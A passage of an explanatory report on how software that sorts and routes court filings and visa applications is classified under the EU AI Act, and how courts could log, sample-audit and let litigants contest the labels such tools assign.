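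A higher refusal rate among red applications didn't prove that the colours influenced officials' decisions, because those applications may have been weaker to begin with, as with cases on light tracks in appeals courts. The Home Office couldn't use the refusals to prove that the tool worked either, because officials had seen the colours before deciding.

The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court could hear the case. It didn't accept the allegations but promised to redesign the process. It had used the tool for about five years and stopped only after outsiders with lawyers challenged it. An applicant could hardly have brought that challenge alone, because she would normally have known that officials had refused her application but not that software had marked it red.

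Finding the people harmed by the Home Office's colour ratings would be harder than finding the faulty divorce forms. A clerk can check a form by adding up a column again, but no calculation can show whether an official would have believed a refused applicant if the file had been rated green instead of red. The Home Office would have to give a sample of old red-rated refusals to officials who couldn't see the rating or the original decision. Even then, some evidence, such as an interview, might be impossible to reproduce.

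## How the law classifies sorting tools

The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on software that helps judges decide cases, but not on most software for court administration. Sorting software is hard to place in either category. Classifying the firm suing Ms Rivera as a lender is clerical work, but the classification determines which legal checks a reviewer makes before ordering her to pay.

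The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and regulates AI according to the harm it could do. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including the administration of justice. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Courts may use a high-risk system if it meets certain requirements, which include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*.

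In recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the lawmakers add that this class should not extend to "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Their examples include removing names from judgments and communication between staff. Triage can meet one of these two tests and fail the other, because sorting a claim is administrative but may affect the individual case.

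The most detailed guide to this line is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released on 19 May 2026. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow them.

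### How a tool gets its class

The provider, usually the company that makes the software, has to classify it before selling it or putting it into use. For a court tool, the Commission's reading comes down to four steps:

1. The provider asks whether the tool's purpose is to help a judicial authority with the facts or the law. If not, the tool is outside point 8(a).
2. If the tool has that purpose and also profiles people, it is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or behaviour.
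3. A tool that doesn't profile anyone is exempt under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or do preparatory work for an assessment.
4. Any other tool that reaches this step is high-risk.

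The provider of an exempt tool must write down why the exemption applies and register the tool in an EU database. Neither requirement applies to a tool that the list doesn't cover in the first place.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples for courts, shows that a small change can move a tool from one class to another.

| What the software does | Class under the draft |
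|---|---|
| Assigns cases to judges by specialisation, workload or holidays | Outside the list |
| Checks that someone has paid the court fee | Outside the list |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | On the list but exempt |
| Groups similar claims by their facts | On the list but exempt |
| Sorts claims by type and recommends whether they are admissible | High-risk |
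| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Drafts small claims decisions, or payment orders for undisputed debts | High-risk |

Most of the matching and drafting tools described earlier, including VICTOR and Learned Hand, would probably be high-risk if European courts used them. The Default Assistant probably would be too, even though it doesn't write the judgment, because the Commission says that helping to assess one element of a case is enough.

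### Labels and rejected filings

Suppose a European court used software to mark each debt claim as coming from a lender or a debt buyer. This is close to the Commission's example of sorting claims by type, so the software would probably be exempt. Recital 53 of the Act also lists sorting incoming documents into categories as a narrow procedural task.

A regulator could argue for a stricter answer. The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly and in light of the principle that an exempt tool should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A label that removes a legal check arguably influences the outcome. But the Commission also writes that a tool that meets one of the conditions needs no separate risk assessment. A provider could cite that passage to defend the exemption, and the examples would support it.

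The classification also depends on whether tools are assessed separately or together. If several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision, the Commission treats them as one system, and parts that would be exempt alone lose their exemption. It gives the example of software that groups repetitive claims, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the ruling. The grouping alone would be exempt, but the combined system is high-risk.

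If the creditor label feeds an AI tool that drafts Ms Rivera's judgment, the classifier would become part of a high-risk system. If the label instead sends her file to a clerk with a printed checklist, the classifier may stay exempt because there is no second AI system to combine it with, even though a wrong label would do the same damage.

Software that rejects filings raises a similar problem. The Commission suggests that flagging incomplete forms so that the applicant can correct them could be a narrow procedural task. For court claims, it denies the exemption to software that recommends whether a case is admissible, even if staff later review the recommendation, unless the software performs "only technical checks". Looking for a signature is presumably a technical check, but rejecting a filing because it lacks one could still lead to a default.

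Checking a deadline is less clearly technical. Subtracting one date from another needs no legal judgment, but deciding which date counts may. In New Jersey, the date of receipt counts for self-represented litigants. Software that used the processing date instead would be making a legal error, and would reject some filings that were on time.

### Tracks and queues

The Commission does not list software that assigns cases to judges as high-risk, but says this could change if the software also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction, or whether one judge or a panel should hear the case. Choosing a track is similar to choosing between one judge and a panel, because it determines how much judicial attention the case gets. Software that read a claim and recommended the light track because the dispute looked simple would therefore have a fair chance of being high-risk, while software that only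 compared the sum claimed with a £10,000 limit probably would not be.

None of the court examples covers software that decides which waiting case goes first. The closest guidance is a general statement that scoring or ranking data is likely to be more than a narrow procedural task. The exemption for preparatory work is also a poor fit, because it excludes tools that evaluate the particular case. A program that reads the papers and scores their urgency would therefore have difficulty qualifying for an exemption.

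But it may not need one, because the provider could argue at the first step that ordering a queue is administration, unrelated to researching facts or law. If that argument succeeds, the program is outside the list and the provider doesn't have to register it; otherwise, the program is probably high-risk. Two companies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same software, and one would face much higher costs than the other.

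Annex III does list triage as high-risk in another field: AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances and other first responders. A few minutes' delay in a court queue is rarely fatal, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. However, an application for protection from a violent partner may be nearly as urgent. Because the list is exhaustive, a regulator can't add court queues by analogy, and the Commission would have to change the list through a formal legal act.

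The rule on profiling may not close this gap. A European version of Australia's Lighthouse that used AI to rate families by their risk of violence would be profiling, because it would evaluate people's behaviour and health from personal data. But profiling removes an exemption only from tools that are already on the list, and the provider could again argue that this one is not, because the rating merely helps the court schedule cases. That argument would be weaker here than for an ordinary queue, because the registrar also uses the rating to decide what reports to order, and those reports become evidence.

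Tools that sort visa applications would be easier to classify, because Annex III separately lists AI that helps examine them. The Commission would exempt software that files visa documents into fixed folders, provided it doesn't hide any, rank them by their value or suggest what to do next. A European version of the Home Office's green, amber and red ratings would do much more than this kind of filing.

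Classification also depends on who uses the software. The Commission says that point 8(a) is not meant to cover judicial administration, the bodies that manage and support the courts. A judge doing administrative work doesn't count as a judicial authority either. Much sorting takes place in registries and clerks' offices, so a provider has another reason to claim that its tool is outside the list. But if a judge asks an outside firm to analyse the material in a case, the firm's software is covered because the firm is acting on the judge's behalf.

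Arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide disputes, also separates running a case from deciding it. Mondaq reports that in July 2026 sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer cases but leave the decisions to arbitrators, warned the Commission that its draft could place duties on the wrong organisations. Their objection has some force, since an institution that only schedules hearings can't control how an arbitrator uses AI. But the arbitrator has little control over the institution's own software if it wrongly removes a document from the file.

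### Why human review doesn't change the class

A provider can't keep a tool out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check its output. The European Commission reasons that the class depends on the tool's purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk tools. The reviewer's role can help a provider show that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory, but it isn't enough on its own.

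The experiments on automation bias support this position, since people often followed wrong advice even when they could check it. If a promise of human review were enough to avoid the rules, nearly every court tool would avoid them, because a judge or clerk signs almost everything.

For sorting tools, however, the Act puts the safeguard in the wrong place. Because the oversight duty doesn't apply to exempt tools, the Act will require human oversight of a draft ruling, which a judge has to read anyway, but not of a label that passes the confidence threshold and goes unread.

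A tool's classification can depend on whether the person or the software works first. The Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points she hasn't addressed, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. This counts as improving work that a person has already done. Software that proposed a ruling before she had written anything could not use that exemption. The distinction favors tools that let a judge form her own view first, which the Los Angeles District Attorney feared Learned Hand would prevent.

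If a European court adopted Brazil's rule that a person must review AI-written text, its drafting tool would still be classified as high-risk. Ferrari and colleagues rate software that recommends a binding precedent as a moderate risk, whereas the Commission's draft classifies software that picks precedents from the facts of a case as high-risk.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for systems on the Annex III list, including court tools, to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October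 2026.

Some court tools will have longer to comply. A high-risk system already in use on the start date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to Legal 500. A court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it without complying for more than two and a half years after the general start date. The grace period applies to a whole type and model of software, so a court could buy the tool in 2028 and still benefit if another customer was already using the same model in 2027.

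This gives providers a reason to avoid significant design changes before 2030, even ones that would reduce errors. It is unclear how often the problem will arise, because the regulation's explanation doesn't settle whether retraining a classifier or changing its confidence threshold is a significant change.

### What a litigant can do about a routing step

The Act regulates the people who make and use the software, so it does little for someone who has already lost a case. National regulators can re-examine a tool's class, order the provider to correct it, and fine a provider that chose the wrong class to avoid the rules. Ms Rivera would still have to use the court's ordinary procedure to reopen her judgment. The Act leaves data protection law in place, so an exemption doesn't remove any rights she has under that law.

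A party has to know about a routing step before she can object to it. Parties learn of the step from the English notice of a provisional track and the Australian order for the Evatt List, but an ordinary filing confirmation in Tarrant County wouldn't reveal a wrong label, and the disclosure policies in Los Angeles and Riverside don't seem to require a court to disclose that AI chose a label.

It is harder for parties to get reasons for a label or to appeal it. In France, a party can't appeal a label separately if it counts as a measure of judicial administration. A court could instead let parties ask for a label to be reviewed, as England does for some decisions by its legal advisers, without holding a hearing each time.

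Checking labels on request need not take much staff time. If a court received 100,000 filings a year, parties questioned 1% of the labels, and a clerk took four minutes to check each one, the checks would take about 67 hours a year. The main weakness is that lawyers would probably make most of the requests. The court would need to tell self-represented litigants, in words they could understand, how their filing was labeled and what would follow from the label.

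Without such a procedure, a litigant normally has to challenge the judgment that followed from the label. This can work if a court entered a default because it had misfiled her answer, since she can show that she responded in time. It doesn't work if her case waited in the wrong place in the queue, because there may be no ruling to set aside and a later court can't give back the lost time.

### Should the class depend on purpose or effect?

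The European Commission defends the short list of high-risk uses as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems. This concern is reasonable for courts, because much of what a classifier does is trivial, such as recognising a change-of-address notice. A small court that had to meet every high-risk duty for such tasks might keep sorting documents by hand instead. Its clerks would still make mistakes, and the AI Act would not cover those mistakes. The Act also would not apply to most of the failures in the previous section, which came from ordinary programs.

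Classifying tools by purpose is also practical because a provider must choose the class before any court uses the tool. At that point, the provider knows what the tool is for but can't have measured its effect on real cases. Court records show that this effect is hard to measure even afterwards.

The objection to an exemption based on the name of a task is that it treats very different errors alike. "Sorting claims by type" can produce a wrong subject code, which affects only the court's statistics, or a wrong creditor label, which removes a legal check. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. In its written assessment, it must describe the tool's purpose and explain why the tool is on the list, which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider doesn't have to include an error rate or explain what happens to a litigant whose filing gets the wrong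 label.

A provider could give that account without waiting for data on outcomes. For each label, it could ask the court what would happen next if the label were wrong, and whether anyone would check the file before the litigant lost a right. If nobody would, the heavier duties would apply to that label. Because court procedures differ, the same classifier might be exempt in one court and high-risk in another. That would make it more expensive to sell across Europe, but the expense would go toward the labels that can cause a litigant to lose a case.

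## Proposals for logging and review

However the law classifies a sorting tool, a court can find the tool's mistakes only if it records what the software did and has someone check part of that record. Scholars have proposed ways to do both, mostly for welfare agencies and other government offices. These proposals rest more on argument and arithmetic than on tests in courts.

### What a log must contain

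Suppose software labels Ms Rivera's answer as general correspondence, and the court then enters a default judgment against her. To find out how this happened, a reviewer would need a log, which is a record that the software writes as it works:

| Entry | Ms Rivera's log |
|---|---|
| Input | The PDF she uploaded, what she typed into the portal, and the choices the portal offered her |
| Software version | The versions of the classifier and of the court's list of filing codes |
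| Scores | General correspondence 0.96, answer 0.03 |
| Threshold | 0.95 on that day |
| Label and route | General correspondence, sent to the records team |
| Queue position | 212th, under a rule that puts correspondence last |
| Draft shown | A default judgment form with "no answer on file" already filled in |
| Human changes | None; a named clerk approved the draft nine days later |

The log shows that the software made the first mistake and that its score was just high enough for the answer to skip a clerk's review. If the log didn't record the threshold, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a clerk should have checked the answer, and if it also lacked the draft, she might blame the clerk for an error that was already on the form. The court could also use the log to find every other filing that a clerk would have seen if the threshold had been 0.97.

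*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) made an early case for audit trails in automated decisions by American government agencies. Texas and Colorado used software to decide who qualified for public benefits. Its designers chose not to include audit trails, so caseworkers couldn't find out what information had led to a refusal. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its health coverage in six months. Citron wanted the law to require every automated system to record the facts and rules behind each small decision, and the name of whoever entered the facts. She expected this to cost something to build but little to run, and thought contractors might leave it out to save money if the law didn't require it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise reports that missing audit trails made automated benefit decisions hard to challenge.

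Even a good audit trail misses some mistakes. If none of the options on a form fits, a person has to guess or give up, and Citron points out that nobody can later review information the person couldn't submit. A court could reduce this gap by logging the options its portal offered and the filings that people started but abandoned.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes keeping records beyond the single decision, from the time an organisation commissions a system until someone investigates its results. The proposal borrows from English administrative law, under which judges generally ask whether an official reached a decision properly, rather than whether it was right. A court's records would show who chose a threshold of 0.95 and why, how the software performed in tests, and whether the contract lets the court inspect the supplier's work. The paper also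 calls for logs of what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the manual. For example, time stamps will show whether clerks approve drafts in batches of 50.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act makes part of this idea compulsory by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It lists the required entries in detail only for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A court tool's log might therefore comply without including the queue position or the draft.

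Under Article 26, a court that uses a high-risk tool must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. But if claims waited about 49 weeks, the average for small claims in England and Wales in 2025, a court that kept logs for only six months could delete them before the hearing. A safer rule would require courts to keep logs until the deadline for challenging the judgment has passed.

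Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires courts using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Many sorting tools fall outside the high-risk class, so courts would often have to adopt these safeguards voluntarily.

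### Checking a random sample

A log can show how a filing got its label, but somebody has to read the filing to know whether the label is right. A court can do this for an audit sample, which it draws at random from the filings that passed automatically. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A court that finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A bound of 0.5% takes about 600 checks without an error, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. These numbers barely depend on the size of the court. At four minutes per filing, 300 checks take 20 hours, while checking all 80,000 automatic filings in the earlier example would take more than 5,300 hours.

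If the software is wrong 2% of the time, 300 checks will turn up about six errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 600 to 3,400 wrong labels among the 80,000. That is narrow enough to show that the court has a problem, but too wide to show whether last month's software update reduced the error rate. With 40 errors in 2,000 checks, the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 2.7%.

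An error rate is even less certain when a review finds only one error. The English courts agency reviewed 455 benefit cases that a fault in its software might have affected, and found one in which a missing document could have changed the outcome. That is a rate of about 0.2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 1.2%, so its upper limit is about 200 times its lower limit. The interval is valid only if the agency chose the 455 cases at random, and it applies only to the group of suspected cases they came from.

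This calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If she notices only three in four, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.3% instead of 1%. She will probably do better if she chooses a label herself before seeing the software's. The court can test her by mixing in filings that experienced staff have already agreed how to label. It should also start a new count whenever the supplier changes the software, because clean checks of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

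### Extra checks where errors do most harm

A simple random sample contains few filings from small groups. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20,000 of the 80,000 automatic filings come from self-represented litigants, and that 5% of these have the wrong label, compared with 1% of lawyers' filings. A random sample of 600 would include only about 150 filings from self-represented litigants. If the court instead checked 300 from each group, it would expect to find 15 errors among the self-represented litigants' filings and three among the lawyers', which makes the difference easier to see.

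The court can't simply add these results together, since 18 errors in 600 would suggest an overall rate of 3%. It has to give each group its true share of the filings:

(0.25 × 5%) + (0.75 × 1%) = 2%

Rejected filings need their own sample because they are rare and the harm can be immediate. The robots in Tarrant County returned about 1.2% of the civil filings they handled, so a random sample of 600 would include only about seven returned filings. They returned only about 220 in the whole year, so a clerk spending four minutes on each could check them all in under 15 hours. Ideally, the clerk would check each one within a day or two, while the filer can still meet the deadline.

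### Finding out whether a label changed the result

An audit sample shows how many labels were wrong, but most of those errors may not have affected the outcome of a case. The easiest way to look for an effect on outcomes is to compare filings just below the threshold, which a clerk checked, with filings just above it, which went unchecked. This requires only the log and the case results, and it doesn't change how the court treats anyone. The comparison can mislead, however, if something else also changes at the threshold. For example, if filings below it also go to a more experienced team, the comparison can't separate the effect of the check from the effect of the team.

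The court could instead have a clerk check a random selection of the filings that score between 0.90 and 0.99. Errors are rare, however, so the effect of checking would be hard to detect. Suppose 5% of these filings have the wrong label, and an uncorrected wrong label raises the chance of a default judgment from 50% to 70%. Checking would then lower the overall default rate among the checked filings by only one percentage point. If about 70% of the cases end in default, the court would need about 33,000 filings in each group, checked and unchecked, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

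The comparison needs far fewer filings if it includes only the mislabelled ones. Clerks check the first group at once and correct the labels. They check the second group only after the court has entered judgment, to find the filings that kept a wrong label throughout. About 90 mislabelled filings in each group would be enough, which means starting with about 1,800 in each. At four minutes per filing, the checks would take 240 hours.

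The ethical problem is that some people in the second group lose because of errors the court could have found sooner. A court that can't check everything already leaves most filings unread, and a lottery is a fair way to choose which ones it checks. But the lottery should exclude urgent matters such as protection orders and evictions, and the court should check the second group while people can still apply to set a judgment aside. It would also have to tell anyone whose label was wrong, even if that led to as many as 90 applications.

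*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) supports a proposal for a similar experiment, in which American appeals courts would pick some light-track cases at random and give them full attention. This would supply L*, the share of light-track appeals that would have succeeded on the full track, which courts can't get from their ordinary records. If full attention raised the success rate from 5% to 8%, the court would need about 1,060 appeals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment is easier to justify because nobody in it gets less attention than usual, but the judges would have to find the extra time.

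These designs assume that one case's treatment doesn't affect another case. Raji and Liu question this assumption when the same judge handles files with and without the software's advice, because seeing the advice in some files may change how she treats the rest. They suggest a remedy from economics, randomising at two levels. Judges might be randomly assigned to see the advice in either a quarter or three-quarters of their files, with the files also chosen at random. A court could then tell whether judges rely on the advice more when they see it more often.

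The same problem is more obvious in queues, because moving one case forward pushes others back. Comparing the cases that moved up with those that moved down would count the same delay twice. A fairer test would randomly assign whole courthouses to the old or new queue rule, though few court systems have enough courthouses for a precise estimate.

Courts can also run the old and new routing systems side by side before relying on the new one. Both label every filing, but only the old label takes effect. If they disagree on 300 filings out of 10,000, staff need to read only those 300 to find out which system was right more often. The court pays for two systems during the test, but the test adds no risk for litigants. It can't reveal errors that both systems make. It also can't show how the new labels would have changed results, because nobody acted on them.

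### Telling people about the label

*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that put them in the wrong category. A court could offer that chance in the confirmation it already sends. The confirmation sent to Ms Rivera might tell her that the court had recorded her document as correspondence, that the claim was still unanswered, and that the debt buyer could win if she didn't respond. It could include a button for asking a clerk to look again, and the court could refuse to enter a default until the clerk had done so.

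Citron describes a label that led to default judgments. American child support agencies used computer matching to find parents who owed money, and sometimes identified the wrong person. One man and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince California officials that he did not owe $206,000. According to a newspaper report that Citron cites, more than 70% of paternity findings in Los Angeles County were by default, and over a fifth of those defaults involved the wrong man. Earlier notice would have helped these men only if it reached them, and some never received any.

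When a high-risk tool makes or helps make decisions about people, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the tool's user to tell those people about it. The article doesn't require this of users of exempt tools, so a litigant might learn that AI helped draft her judgment without learning that other software had labelled her answer.

A right to contest a label also relies on the person the label may have harmed to challenge it. For this reason, Cobbe and colleagues criticise proposals that expect the public to understand and challenge the models that affect them. Notice is therefore a poor substitute for auditing a sample of cases, which can find the error in Ms Rivera's case even if she never opens the email.

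Showing evidence beside a suggestion can make the suggestion easier to check. The Default Assistant provides quotations, for example, though in Los Angeles they didn't measurably help students notice missing proof of ownership. A label could likewise come with the sentence that most influenced it. A clerk who sees "I do not owe this money" beside "general correspondence" can spot the mistake in a few seconds, but only if she looks at the filing.

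### Using predictions to find likely mistakes

Software can also help choose which cases a judge should look at again. Copus trained a model on 16,357 civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided between 1996 and 2010, using details such as the subject, the trial judge and whether each party had a lawyer. For 1,890 later appeals, the model estimated what share of the court's possible three-judge panels would reverse the ruling. If staff recommended upholding a ruling that 85% of panels would probably reverse, a judge would know to read the file more closely, but would still make her own decision.

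The model identified some doubtful decisions. Among published decisions that more than 70% of panels would probably have made differently, 29% had a dissent, compared with about 17% of all published decisions in the data. But the model is far from precise. Given one reversed ruling and one upheld ruling, it ranks the reversed one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A dissent also doesn't prove that the majority was wrong.

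Copus would use these estimates instead of the rule of thumb that appeals without a lawyer are easy. American appeals courts routinely send such appeals to staff attorneys first. But about 10% of the self-represented civil appeals had estimates in the same range as other civil cases. Among the self-represented civil appeals with an estimate above 20%, the court reversed 38%.

The model's weakness is that it learns what counts as an error from the court's own decisions. If judges stopped looking for good arguments in appeals without lawyers, the model will rate those appeals as hopeless and help keep them unread. Copus therefore suggests a separate, lower cut-off for these appeals and random checks that include more of them. He also proposes that committees of lawyers and professors decide some cases independently, to give the model better examples.

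A trial court would need these corrections even more. The Los Angeles court's reviewers missed serious defects, so a model trained on its past judgments could learn to ignore a missing sale document. The court would have to train the model on the auditors' answers instead.

### Objections

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

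This is a strong argument against relying on a clerk's signature. It is weaker against audit samples, which don't depend on someone catching every mistake as it happens. Checkers will still miss some errors, but a court can measure how many by giving them filings whose correct classification is already known, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. Public approval is harder to arrange for courts. If a legislature had to approve each classifier, it could gain influence over how judges run their courts, and clerks would go on making errors while it deliberated. A court could instead publish its test results and invite comments before it starts using the software.

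Citron puts more trust in individual reviewers. She would train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how they relied on the computer. In Skitka's second flight experiment, people given such training followed fewer wrong instructions but did not miss fewer events. This training might help a judge who reads a bad draft, but it is unlikely to help a clerk notice a file that the software never flagged.

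Reviewers may also have too little time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review Gmail account bans "are on a tight schedule". Six hundred random checks and 220 rejected filings would take a large court only about 55 hours a year, but the court has to set that time aside. NCSC lists only subscription fees and the usual IT staff as the Texas court's costs once its filing software was fully running. The checks may also help preserve staff skills, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission fears could decline if courts rely too heavily on AI.

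Keeping detailed logs for a long time can compromise privacy. A family court's log might reveal who reported violence, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could attract law enforcement or surveillance programmes. A court can reduce the risk by storing a link to each document instead of a second copy, limiting who can open the log, and recording everyone who does. If it seals or expunges a case, it has to do the same to the case's log entries, or the log will still contain a record that a judge ordered removed.

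Records of drafts and rulings could also put pressure on judges. Copus proposes publicly listing how many of each judge's unpublished decisions depart sharply from the model's predictions. In his illustration for the Ninth Circuit, the counts range from one to 14. A judge could lower her count by reading more carefully, but also by ruling as the model predicts. The six-month list for late motions, which also put pressure on judges, made them faster but seems to have led to more reversals. France, by contrast, banned analysis that profiles judges. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the 2019 ban carries a penalty of up to five years in prison, and France's Constitutional Council warned of undesirable pressure on judges' decisions.

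A court can avoid most of this pressure by sending flagged decisions privately to the judges concerned and publishing only totals. Routing logs threaten judicial independence less because they mainly record what software and clerks did before a judge was involved.

The last objection is that nobody will read the logs. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that recording everything can leave reviewers with too much to search through to find what matters. A court can guard against this by deciding in advance who checks the sample and what happens if the results are bad. For example, it could stop automatic processing and have a clerk review every filing if a sample of 300 contains seven or more errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample would trigger this rule needlessly about 3% of the time. If the rate were 3%, a sample would trigger it about 80% of the time.
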